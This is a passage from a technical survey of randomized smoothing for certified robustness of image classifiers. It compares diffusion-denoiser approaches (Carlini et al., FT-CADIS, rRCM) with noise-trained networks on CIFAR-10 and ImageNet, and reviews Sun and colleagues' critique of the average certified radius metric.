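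### Separating the denoiser, the model size and the data

The ImageNet comparison changes the denoiser, the size of the networks and the amount of training data at once. Experiments on CIFAR-10 partly separate these effects. Carlini and colleagues paired a 50-million-parameter diffusion model, trained only on CIFAR-10, with two classifiers: a Wide-ResNet with 36 million parameters, also trained only on CIFAR-10, and a vision transformer (ViT) with 87 million, pretrained on a much larger collection of images. They also fine-tuned both classifiers, training them further on denoised images with their true labels.

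| Base classifier | Extra images | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | no | 67.4 | 57.6 | 47.8 | 38.3 |
| SmoothAdv | yes | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |
| Plain ensemble of ten | no | 70.6 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 38.8 |
| Denoiser, Wide-ResNet | no | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Denoiser, fine-tuned Wide-ResNet | no | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| Denoiser, ViT | yes | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
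| Denoiser, fine-tuned ViT | yes | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

Denoising leads at radii 0.25 and 0.5 and trails at larger radii. The lead at 0.25 is uncertain because the SmoothAdv paper reported 81% at that radius with extra images. The table's lower figure for SmoothAdv covers only the three usual noise levels, and its best network at this radius probably used $\sigma=0.12$. The denoiser might also do better at that noise level.

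Replacing the Wide-ResNet with the ViT adds five to seven points at every radius, but it changes both the model size and the training data. Fine-tuning the Wide-ResNet adds six points at radius 0.25 and ten at radius 1.0, with no extra images. When both are fine-tuned, the ViT is 2.6 points ahead at radius 0.25 and 0.9 behind at radius 1.0. The larger pretrained classifier therefore seems to help mainly because it classifies denoised images more accurately, which a smaller network can learn to do through fine-tuning.

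The denoiser's own effect depends on the noise level. The next table compares the Wide-ResNet without fine-tuning to Cohen and colleagues' Gaussian-trained ResNet-110. Neither uses extra images.

| $\sigma$ | Base classifier | $r=0$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian training | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 |
| | Denoiser, Wide-ResNet | 83.8 | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 0 |
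| 0.5 | Gaussian training | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 |
| | Denoiser, Wide-ResNet | 65.8 | 54.7 | 43.7 | 34.2 | 26.1 |
| 1.0 | Gaussian training | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 |
| | Denoiser, Wide-ResNet | 33.2 | 28.0 | 22.8 | 18.0 | 13.6 |

Denoising is far better at $\sigma=0.25$, about equal at 0.5 except at the largest radii, and far worse at 1.0. Some of its advantage at low noise may come from model size, since the ResNet-110 has fewer than two million parameters. Carlini and colleagues did not train a comparably large network directly on noisy images.

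They found that a diffusion model works better than earlier denoisers because it is trained on the full range of noise levels. With a version trained only at $\sigma=0.5$, the ViT's accuracy on denoised images at that noise level was 60.1%, compared with 72.3% for the standard version. The standard version was also better at $\sigma=0.25$ (85.5% against 79.0%) and $\sigma=1.0$ (44.8% against 35.5%).

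### Why denoised images differ from clean ones

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace the difference to errors in the predicted noise. If the noisy copy is $x+\sigma\epsilon$ and the diffusion model predicts the noise as $\hat\epsilon$, subtracting the prediction gives

$$\hat x = x+\sigma(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon).$$

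Any error in the prediction stays in the image, multiplied by $\sigma$. Across 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the denoised images were much closer to the originals than the noisy copies were, but the remaining distance grew with $\sigma$. The classifier therefore receives images from a different distribution than its training images, which is called covariate shift.

A better diffusion model could not remove the error entirely. The model is trained to minimize squared error, so its best estimate is the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. If a pixel is equally likely to be black or white, the best estimate is gray. Under heavy noise the estimate is blurry, unlike the sharp photographs the classifier was trained on.

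Running the diffusion model for many steps produces sharper images, but the standard procedure adds fresh noise at each step and can introduce details that change the class. Carlini and colleagues got better results from a sampler that adds no fresh noise. At $\sigma=1.0$, it raised the Wide-ResNet's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, and the ViT's from 50.8% to 54.0%. Much of the Wide-ResNet's difficulty therefore came from blur, since the noisy images contained enough information for much higher accuracy.

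The sampler runs the diffusion model 35 times for each noisy copy, which takes a lot of compute when certification needs thousands of copies. *DensePure* (2022) also uses a multi-step process and repeats all of it several times. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which DensePure took up to 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet image with only 10,000 noisy copies.

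### Adversarial training against the denoiser's errors

Fine-tuning on randomly drawn noise rarely exposes the classifier to the denoiser's worst errors. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for them, using the objective

$$\min_{\text{weights}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\epsilon}\;-\log F_y\big(\hat x(\epsilon)\big)\Big],$$

where $F_y$ is the classifier's probability for the true class and $\hat x(\epsilon)$ is the image after noising and denoising. One training step goes as follows:

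1. Draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, add it to the image at level $\sigma$, and denoise the result.
2. Compute the classifier's loss and its gradient with respect to $\epsilon$, passing back through both the classifier and the denoiser.
3. Move each value of $\epsilon$ by 0.1 (0.05 on ImageNet) in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Add the altered noise to the original image, denoise again, and update only the classifier on the result.

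The search can repeat the third step, but does it only once on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For a CIFAR-10 image at $\sigma=0.5$, that step moves the noisy copy a distance of about 2.8. The search resembles the one in CAT-RS, but adds a denoiser between the noise and the classifier.

The results below are certified accuracies in percent. The last column gives the best noise-trained result from the same paper's comparison or, for ImageNet, from the first table above.

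| Dataset | Radius | Pretrained | Fine-tuned, random noise | Fine-tuned, adversarial noise | Best noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 92.4 | 93.6 | 94.6 | 98.2 |
| | 1.25 | 89.0 | 89.8 | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 61.4 | 69.6 | 69.6 | 74.9 |
| | 0.5 | 45.2 | 57.0 | 62.8 | 63.4 |
| | 1.0 | 23.0 | 42.8 | 46.6 | 39.6 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 62 | 68 | 74 | 57 |
| | 2.0 | 30 | 39 | 40 | 30 |
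| | 3.0 | 13 | 22 | 29 | 23 |

On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-110 classifier, ordinary fine-tuning produces most of the improvement, and the adversarial search adds at most six points. The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, so each has a standard error of up to five points. The one to seven points that the search adds there are therefore weak evidence that it helps.

The CIFAR-10 results at large radii are surprisingly high. At $\sigma=1.0$, the method certifies 36.0% of images at radius 1.5, compared with 24.9% for CAT-RS and about 30% for the best noise-trained ensembles. The test covered 500 images, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but no other group has reported similar ones.

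The gap is even larger on MNIST. At $\sigma=1.0$, a pretrained classifier behind the denoiser certifies 80% of images at radius 2.25 without fine-tuning, while the best noise-trained network certifies 34%. Diffusion models usually work with pixel values from −1 to 1, where distances are twice as large as on the usual scale, so a failure to halve the radii could produce such a gap. The paper does not give the pixel scale for MNIST.

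The reported average certified radii (ACRs) are not comparable with those in other papers either. For CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=1.0$, Hedayatnia and colleagues report an ACR of 1.774, but their certified accuracies imply an ACR of at most about 1.17. Multiplying 1.774 by the clean accuracy of 60% gives 1.06, which is below that limit, so they probably averaged over only the correctly classified images.

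### Leaving out images the denoiser has ruined

A classifier can learn to recognize a cat that the denoiser has blurred, but if the denoiser has hallucinated a dog in place of the cat, training on the label "cat" teaches the classifier something false. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces FT-CADIS, which trains only on the denoised copies that the current classifier labels correctly. If the classifier mislabels every copy of an image, FT-CADIS keeps the one with the highest score for the true class. If the classifier labels every copy correctly, FT-CADIS adds an adversarial loss on copies perturbed after denoising.

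An ablation on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=1.0$, using 1,000 test images, isolates the two parts.

| Fine-tuning loss | $r=0$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All copies | 54.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 17.3 |
| All copies, plus adversarial loss | 52.4 | 40.4 | 31.2 | 21.9 |
| Correctly labeled copies, plus adversarial loss | 48.1 | 40.6 | 32.5 | 23.7 |

As with CAT-RS, the adversarial loss brings most of the gain. Leaving out misclassified copies lowers clean accuracy by another four points, although Jang and colleagues present it as a way to protect accuracy. The classifier also mislabels copies that are merely difficult, so the rule discards some useful examples along with the hallucinated ones. Applying the adversarial loss to every image reduced accuracy to 11%.

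On ImageNet, FT-CADIS updates only 0.9 million of the classifier's 87 million parameters by using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) instead fine-tunes the diffusion model and smooths selectively among several noise levels. The resulting system keeps clean accuracy high but certifies fewer ImageNet images than Carlini and colleagues' system at every radius for which Jang and colleagues list both.

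### Pretraining on noisy images without labels

Lei and colleagues' Robust Representation Consistency Model (rRCM) is a single ViT that classifies noisy images directly, without a separate denoiser. They first pretrain it without labels to give an image similar internal representations at different noise levels.

For each image $x^i$ in a batch, it draws one noise vector $\epsilon^i$ and forms two copies at neighboring noise levels, $u^i=x^i+t_n\epsilon^i$ and the slightly cleaner $v^i=x^i+t_{n-1}\epsilon^i$. The network $g$ turns each copy into a vector. The loss for the image is

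$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(g(u^i),g(v^i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(g(u^i),g(v^j))/\tau\big)}, \qquad \tau=0.2,$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and the sum runs over all images in the batch. The loss is low when $u^i$ is much closer to its own cleaner copy than to those of other images. In a batch of three, cosines of 0.9 with its own copy and 0.3 and 0.1 with the others give a loss of 0.07, while cosines of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 give 0.68.

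Training holds the cleaner copy's vector fixed and moves the noisier copy's vector towards it. Repeating this over many pairs of noise levels links heavily noised images to clean ones through a chain of small steps. Matching noisy images directly to clean ones worked less well, especially at high noise. A second loss of the same form compares two differently cropped and recolored versions of each clean image. Without it, the network tended to learn trivial features.

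Lei and colleagues describe each pair as neighboring points on the path a diffusion model takes from noise to an image. They approximate this path by scaling a single noise vector, so the pretraining does not need a diffusion model.

Fine-tuning then adds a linear layer and trains the whole network with labels, separately for each $\sigma$. It uses an early version of the consistency regularization loss. Lei and colleagues had trouble training a ViT from scratch with this loss, but the pretrained network converged smoothly.

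At test time, each noisy copy goes through the network once. On one NVIDIA A800 card, certifying an ImageNet image with 10,000 copies took 6 seconds with the 90-million-parameter rRCM. A diffusion model and a ViT together took 3 minutes 52 seconds, about 39 times as long. With the full 100,000 copies, rRCM took 53 seconds, and a deeper version with 177 million parameters took 1 minute 41 seconds.

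The pretraining takes a lot of compute. It runs for 600,000 steps with 4,096 images each, equivalent to about 1,900 passes through ImageNet, and fine-tuning adds 150 passes for each noise level. Gaussian training takes about 90 passes.

The deeper rRCM certifies 64.0%, 51.2%, 40.0% and 32.6% of ImageNet images at radii 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Lei and colleagues report that it beats diffusion denoising at every radius, but they ran the denoising baseline with a weaker classifier than BEiT-large. Carlini and colleagues' figures for diffusion denoising are 7 points higher than rRCM's at radius 0.5 and 3 points higher at 1.0, but 2 to 3 points lower at 1.5 and 2.0. Lei and colleagues tested 500 images, so only the difference at radius 0.5 is clearly larger than chance would explain.

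On CIFAR-10, some of rRCM's best results came from fine-tuning at twice the smoothing noise. With smoothing at $\sigma=0.5$, fine-tuning at $\sigma=1.0$ gave 39.2% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, compared with 36.4% for fine-tuning at $\sigma=0.5$, but clean accuracy was seven points lower. Heavier training noise could raise certified accuracy here, unlike in Cohen and colleagues' test, so it may be worth trying with a pretrained network.

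### Where noise-specific training remains competitive

The table compares the two most complete systems with the best noise-trained result at each radius, including ensembles. A dash means the paper reports no number.

| Base classifier | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | ImageNet, 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best noise-trained, no extra images | 73.0 | 52.4 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 57.0 | 45.0 | 30.4 | 29.0 |
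| rRCM | 73.4 | 48.0 | 39.2 | – | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 25.0 |
| FT-CADIS | 80.3 | 54.5 | 39.9 | 23.5 | 71.9 | 60.1 | 39.4 | 30.7 |

On CIFAR-10, networks trained from scratch on noisy images remain competitive at large radii, matching FT-CADIS at about 1.0 and clearly beating it at 1.5. They also use far fewer parameters and no extra images. However, the result from Hedayatnia and colleagues would put denoising ahead at large radii too if others can reproduce it.

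On ImageNet, FT-CADIS leads at every radius in the table, though the difference at radius 2.5 is within sampling error. Its classifier was pretrained on about two billion captioned images, and none of the noise-trained networks in these comparisons had the same advantage. The results therefore don't show that denoising is better than noise training when data and model size are equal.

Noise-trained networks also certify images much faster than denoising systems. Lei and colleagues found that a standard noise-trained network took 4 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image, while a system with a denoiser took 52 seconds. On ImageNet, a noise-trained ResNet-50 took 80 seconds with 100,000 noisy copies. At the speed they measured for 10,000 copies, the denoising system would need about 39 minutes for 100,000.

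A diffusion model with a fine-tuned classifier is the most accurate choice for small radii on ordinary photographs, if the extra computation is acceptable. Its advantage depends on having a good diffusion model for the kind of image being classified. Without one, training the classifier on noisy images is much simpler than training a denoiser first.

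## 2024 to 2025: the case against the average certified radius

Since 2020, researchers have presented most new training methods as progress because they raised the average certified radius (ACR). In a paper released in 2024 and published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, Sun and colleagues argue that ACR rewards the wrong improvements and that the field should stop using it. They support this with a theorem, measurements of existing networks, and a training method that raises ACR by concentrating on easy images.

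### A useless classifier with a high score

A classifier that gives every image the same label wins every vote, so the only limit on its certified radius is the number of noisy copies. With $K$ classes, the most common class makes up at least $1/K$ of the images, and on those the classifier is right. Its ACR is therefore at least

$$\frac{\sigma}{K}\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/N}\big),$$

where $N$ is the certification budget and $\alpha$ the allowed probability of error. As $N$ grows, $\alpha^{1/N}$ approaches 1 and the ACR grows without limit. (The proof has a fraction upside down. To reach an ACR of $M$, the budget must be at least $\log\alpha/\log\Phi(MK/\sigma)$.)

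On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally sized classes, the constant classifier has an ACR of only 0.38 at $\sigma=1.0$ with the usual 100,000 noisy copies of each image. To match the 0.844 of the best network in the paper, it would need about $4\times10^{17}$ copies of each image, far too many to run in practice.

The problem appears at ordinary budgets when there are two classes. Sun and colleagues compare the constant classifier with one that gives the true class 90% of the vote on every image, on a balanced dataset with $\sigma=1$ and $\alpha=0.001$.

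| $N$ | Bound on $p_A$, constant | ACR, constant | Bound on $p_A$, 90% of votes | ACR, 90% of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.871 | 0.565 | 0.707 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.750 | 0.775 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.966 | 0.913 | 0.818 | 0.909 |

At $N=50$, the constant classifier wins all 50 votes, which gives a lower bound of $0.001^{1/50}=0.871$ and a radius of 1.13. It is right on half of the images, so its ACR is 0.565. The other classifier wins 45 of the 50 votes, which gives a bound of 0.707 and a radius of 0.544 on every image. The other classifier leads at $N=100$, but the constant classifier is ahead again at $N=200$ and stays ahead after that. At the usual number of samples, the constant classifier's ACR is about 1.9 and the other's is about 1.3.

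Certified accuracy at a single large radius can be just as misleading as ACR, because it can also favor the constant classifier, which hardly anyone would choose because it ignores its input. At a target radius of 1.5, the constant classifier's certified accuracy is 50%, while the other classifier's is 0% because its true radius is 1.28. The full certified accuracy curve would make the problem obvious.

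### The value of the last few votes

The certified radius rises more steeply as $p_A$ approaches 1. Its slope near the sampling ceiling is about 1,400 times its slope just above $p_A=0.5$.

With the usual budget, raising the true class's vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the certified radius from about $2.3\sigma$ to $3.0\sigma$. Raising the share from 0 to 0.76 also adds about $0.7\sigma$. ACR therefore increases by the same amount whether training corrects nine votes in a thousand on an easy image or teaches the network to recognize an image it always got wrong. The radius is zero until the share passes one half, so raising the share from 0.10 to 0.40 does not change ACR.

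The average certified radius gives no credit below one half because of the usual certificate. The general radius discussed in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* would give some hard images a positive radius, but the last few votes on easy images would still count for much more.

The steep slope also comes from the radius formula, and the extra radius on an easy image is a real gain in robustness. But ACR counts each unit of radius equally on every image, so raising one image's radius from 3.0 to 3.5 can make up for losing all protection on another image whose radius was 0.5.

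### How existing methods treat easy and hard images

Training methods do not optimize ACR itself, so Sun and colleagues checked whether they also favor easy images, as ACR does. They measured the distribution of $p_A$, the true class's share of the vote, over the CIFAR-10 test images. Compared with Gaussian training, the newer methods produced more images with $p_A$ close to 0 and more with $p_A$ close to 1. At all three noise levels, Gaussian training had the most images with $p_A$ above any threshold from 0.5 to about 0.65. On ImageNet, the newer methods also generally left more images with $p_A$ below 0.5.

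These distributions show that fewer images end up with a majority of votes for the true class. They can't show whether the same images lost votes under each method, because they don't identify individual images.

The paper also compares easy and hard images by the average L2 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the weights, for networks trained at $\sigma=0.5$. An image with a larger gradient has more influence on the weight update.

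| Training | Easy images | Hard images | Ratio | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 10.10 | 22.67 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| SmoothAdv | 5.60 | 5.62 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 14.99 | 19.32 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| SmoothMix | 11.72 | 11.79 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CAT-RS | 30.45 | 7.12 | 4.28 | 0.76 |

Under Gaussian training, a hard image influences the weights more than twice as much as an easy one, because its loss is larger. Every other method lowers this ratio, and CAT-RS, which drops the harder noisy copies of uncertain images, gives easy images more influence than hard ones. But the ratio does not determine the ACR. Consistency regularization has a lower ratio than SmoothAdv and a higher ACR, and SmoothMix has a higher ACR than SmoothAdv with practically the same ratio.

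### Three changes to Gaussian training

If concentrating on easy images is enough to raise ACR, a simple method designed to do so should match the best existing ones. Sun and colleagues built such a method from Gaussian training with four noise draws per image, and made three changes partway through the 150 training epochs on CIFAR-10.

The most direct change is to discard hard images. After 60 or 70 epochs, the method estimates $p_A$ for every training image from 100 noisy copies and permanently removes those with an estimate below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. This leaves 91% of the training set at $\sigma=0.25$, 80% at $\sigma=0.5$ and 58% at $\sigma=1.0$. The number of training steps stays the same, so each remaining image is used more often.

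The method also samples images according to their approximate certified radius. Every ten epochs, it runs 16 noisy copies of each image through the network and computes a lower bound $\hat p_A$ with $\alpha=0.1$. The sampling weight is

$$w=\max\left\{1,\;\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\hat p_A)}{\Phi^{-1}(0.75)}\right\}.$$

Taken literally, this gives an image with 16 correct votes a weight of 1.64. But the paper describes 0.75 as the smallest vote share with a positive radius in this setting, which suggests the divisor should be the radius certified by 12 of 16 votes. The largest weight would then be about 7. Anyone reimplementing the method should check the divisor in the released code.

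The remaining change makes the noise harder. Like CAT-RS, the method searches for noise that causes mistakes on easy images:

1. Draw a noise vector and add it to the image. If the network mislabels the result, use that noise as it is.
2. Otherwise, move the noise vector a short step in the direction that increases the loss, and rescale it to its original L2 norm.
3. Repeat the second step until the network makes a mistake or the search reaches its limit of three to six steps.

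Vectors with the same norm have the same probability density under Gaussian noise, so the method keeps the norm fixed. CAT-RS also keeps the altered noise within a distance of 1.0 from the original draw. Sun and colleagues say that removing this restriction lets the search explore a much larger space. With their settings, however, the steps add up to only about 0.75, 1.5 and 2.0 at the three noise levels, so the two searches cover similar distances.

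### The methods side by side

The following CIFAR-10 results are for $\sigma=0.5$, with certified accuracies in percent. "Easy-focused" is the method with all three changes.

| Training | $r=0$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 0.562 |
| MACER | 64.7 | 57.4 | 49.5 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 19.2 | 12.0 | 0.680 |
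| SmoothAdv | 65.3 | 57.8 | 49.9 | 41.7 | 33.7 | 19.5 | 12.9 | 0.684 |
| Consistency | 64.1 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 42.9 | 35.9 | 22.6 | 16.0 | 0.716 |
| SmoothMix | 60.6 | 55.2 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 20.5 | 0.738 |
| CAT-RS | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 44.6 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 20.6 | 0.757 |
| Easy-focused | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 38.9 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 0.760 |

The method with the highest ACR has the lowest clean accuracy, and Gaussian training has the lowest ACR and the highest clean accuracy. At radius 0.5, the six newer methods are within 1.2 points of one another in certified accuracy. Their ACRs differ mainly because their certified accuracies differ at radii above 1.0.

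At the other two noise levels, the pattern is similar.

| $\sigma$ | Training | $r=0$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 32.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.486 |
| | MACER | 78.7 | 68.3 | 55.9 | 40.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.529 |
| | CAT-RS | 76.3 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.562 |
| | Easy-focused | 76.6 | 69.1 | 59.3 | 48.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.564 |
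| 1.0 | Gaussian | 51.5 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 29.4 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 2.3 | 0.534 |
| | Consistency | 45.7 | 42.0 | 37.8 | 33.7 | 30.0 | 22.9 | 11.6 | 0.757 |
| | CAT-RS | 43.2 | 40.2 | 37.2 | 34.3 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 14.2 | 0.815 |
| | Easy-focused | 42.0 | 39.4 | 36.5 | 33.9 | 31.1 | 25.6 | 16.1 | 0.844 |

Sun and colleagues say that their method consistently has the highest ACR, but its lead is clear only at $\sigma=1.0$. Over three training runs, its average ACR was 0.561 at $\sigma=0.25$ and 0.759 at $\sigma=0.5$, with standard deviations of 0.002 and 0.001. CAT-RS practically tied with it, scoring 0.562 and 0.757. A tie is enough for their argument, because they aimed to show that a simple focus on easy images can match years of work on ACR.

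On ImageNet, they left out the reweighting to save time and discarded only images with a vote share below 0.1 or 0.2. The method achieved 95%, 96% and 85% of the best existing improvement in ACR over Gaussian training at $\sigma=0.25$, 0.5 and 1.0. CAT-RS is an exception to the claim that every newer method is worse at small radii, since it matches the clean accuracy of the one-draw Gaussian baseline on ImageNet at $\sigma=1.0$.

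### What each change contributes

Sun and colleagues also tested each change alone and in combination. These are the CIFAR-10 results at $\sigma=0.5$.

| Training | $r=0$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, as listed in the ablation | 65.7 | 54.9 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 8.3 | 0.525 |
| Gaussian, as listed in the main results | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 0.562 |
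| Discarding | 68.4 | 59.4 | 49.5 | 29.0 | 13.0 | 0.627 |
| Reweighting | 68.1 | 59.7 | 50.3 | 31.7 | 16.2 | 0.662 |
| Adversarial noise | 63.4 | 56.2 | 49.1 | 34.5 | 22.1 | 0.701 |
| Discarding and reweighting | 68.5 | 60.1 | 51.0 | 32.4 | 16.7 | 0.672 |
| Discarding and adversarial noise | 63.4 | 56.8 | 50.1 | 37.0 | 24.4 | 0.731 |
| Reweighting and adversarial noise | 56.1 | 52.1 | 47.3 | 38.6 | 29.1 | 0.741 |
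| All three | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 | 0.760 |

The paper does not explain why the ablation has a different Gaussian baseline. That baseline's figures are identical to those Jeong and Shin published in 2020 for training with one noise draw, so the ablation probably compares four-draw methods with a one-draw baseline. Against the four-draw baseline, discarding alone raises the ACR by 0.065 instead of 0.102.

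Compared with the corrected baseline, discarding and reweighting together leave clean accuracy almost unchanged (68.5%, against 68.7%) and raise certified accuracy at every nonzero radius, a result the paper does not emphasize. The same is true at $\sigma=0.25$. At these noise levels, nearly all of the loss of clean accuracy comes from the adversarial noise, alone or combined with reweighting. Discarding hard images on top of the other two changes raises clean accuracy from 56.1% to 59.3%.

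So the two changes that most explicitly neglect hard images do little harm at low and moderate noise. A likely reason is that the network would never have learned an image it still gets wrong on most noisy copies after 70 epochs, so training on that image uses up capacity that could help with others. At $\sigma=1.0$, where discarding removes 42% of the training set, the harm is greater. Discarding alone lowers clean accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%, and combining it with reweighting gives 48.8%.

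The strength of the adversarial search controls the tradeoff. At $\sigma=0.5$, halving the step size from the chosen setting raises clean accuracy from 59.3% to 64.2%. The resulting network certifies 38.1% of images at radius 1.0, less than a point below the chosen setting, and is at least as good as consistency regularization at every listed radius. Selecting by ACR would still favor the chosen setting, 0.760 to 0.744, although many users would prefer the network with five points more clean accuracy.

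### How far the criticism reaches

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made progress at large radii. At $\sigma=0.5$, CAT-RS's certified accuracy is 15 points higher than Gaussian training's at radius 1.0, and it is lower only at radii below about 0.3. Someone who needs a radius of 1.0 and has no use for predictions without that guarantee loses nothing by choosing CAT-RS over Gaussian training.

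The loss matters when people also rely on the predictions for ordinary images. The paper's example is a face recognition system with a high ACR that never learns to recognize certain difficult faces. Neither an average over all images nor certified accuracy at a large radius would reveal this.

The evidence that ACR caused the neglect of hard images is weaker than the evidence that ACR fails to penalize it. SmoothAdv was published in 2019, before anyone used ACR to evaluate these methods, and its paper reported certified accuracy at each radius. It already sacrificed clean accuracy for larger radii, and its gradients are weighted more towards easy images than those of consistency regularization, which came after ACR. Any method that aims for a large radius can benefit from concentrating on images that can reach it. ACR probably encouraged this because papers could claim the best result without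 improving certified accuracy at every radius. Only three of the 13 papers surveyed by Sun and colleagues improved it at every radius.

### Reporting the best accuracy at each radius

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels, for a fixed certification budget. The following table applies this to their own CIFAR-10 results.

| Training | $r=0$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
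|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 34.0 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 |
| MACER | 78.7 | 68.3 | 55.9 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 23.8 | 18.6 |
| SmoothAdv | 73.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 47.5 | 33.7 | 24.0 | 18.4 |
| Consistency | 75.8 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 46.0 | 35.9 | 22.9 | 16.6 |
| SmoothMix | 77.1 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 45.0 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 18.6 |
| CAT-RS | 76.3 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 19.3 |
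| Easy-focused | 76.6 | 69.1 | 59.3 | 48.3 | 38.9 | 29.0 | 20.6 |

On this measure, the newer methods look much better than Gaussian training. All of them beat it at every radius above zero, except SmoothAdv at radius 0.25. The method designed to exploit ACR scores highest at every radius above zero, so the recommended measure penalizes it for neglecting hard images only at radius zero.

The table also omits the clean accuracy of the network behind each entry. The easy-focused network that certifies 38.9% of images at radius 1.0 has a clean accuracy of 59.3%, not the 76.6% in the first column.

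### Reporting the distribution of p_A

When budgets vary, the paper recommends publishing the distribution of $p_A$, measured with a large number of noisy copies such as 100,000. Readers can then work out the certified accuracy for a smaller budget without running the network again. For a network trained at $\sigma=1.0$, a target radius of 0.5, and a budget of 100 copies with $\alpha=0.01$, the steps are:

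1. The lower bound on $p_A$ has to reach $\Phi(0.5/1.0)=0.69$.
2. With 100 copies, this takes 81 correct votes, so an image needs a $p_A$ of about 0.81.
3. For the easy-focused network, 31.6% of test images have a $p_A$ of at least 0.81, so its expected certified accuracy is 31.6%.

With the full budget, the same network certifies 36.5% at this radius, so the smaller budget lowers certified accuracy by about five percentage points. The calculation is approximate because an image with a $p_A$ of exactly 0.81 would reach 81 votes only about half the time.

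For a given $\sigma$, the conversion also works in reverse, so readers can recover the distribution above one half from a published certified accuracy curve. Only the distribution shows how images are spread below one half, where it can distinguish a network that is nearly right from one that is far from right.

Sun and colleagues propose calling one network better than another only if it has more images above every vote-share threshold from 0.5 to 1. This rule often leaves two networks unranked. At $\sigma=0.25$, the easy-focused method ranks above CAT-RS, which ranks above both consistency regularization and SmoothAdv. At $\sigma=0.5$, the only ranking the paper lists is CAT-RS above SmoothMix. None of the newer methods ranks above Gaussian training at any noise level, because Gaussian training is always ahead at the lowest thresholds. Comparing networks with different noise levels requires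 converting vote shares back to radii, because doubling $\sigma$ doubles the radius that the same vote share certifies.

### What papers have reported since

Papers from 2025 and 2026 have followed the recommendations only in part. *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, by three of the same authors, reports certified accuracy at each radius in its main results, but not ACR. Those results also omit the distribution of $p_A$, although the paper certifies with 10,000 noisy copies instead of the usual 100,000. For large radii, one experiment uses a network from the ACR paper that *Dual Randomized Smoothing* describes as the best available for that purpose.

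In September 2025, Hedayatnia and colleagues still described ACR as a measure of overall robustness and claimed the best ACR to date on ImageNet. They did not cite the critique. But they reported certified accuracy at each radius and put the same network's clean accuracy beside every entry, so readers can easily see the loss of clean accuracy that comes with a large radius.

In June 2026, Sadig and colleagues published a separate curve of certified accuracy for each noise level. A month later, *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reported certified accuracy from only 200 noisy copies per input. At the usual $\alpha=0.001$, 200 unanimous votes certify a radius of $1.8\sigma$, less than half the usual maximum. The distribution of $p_A$ would let readers compare such results with those based on more noisy copies.

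## 2020 to 2026: letting the noise level differ between inputs

No classifier with a single $\sigma$ achieves the best certified accuracy at every radius. If $\sigma$ could differ between inputs, one classifier might approach or even exceed the best single-$\sigma$ accuracy at each radius.

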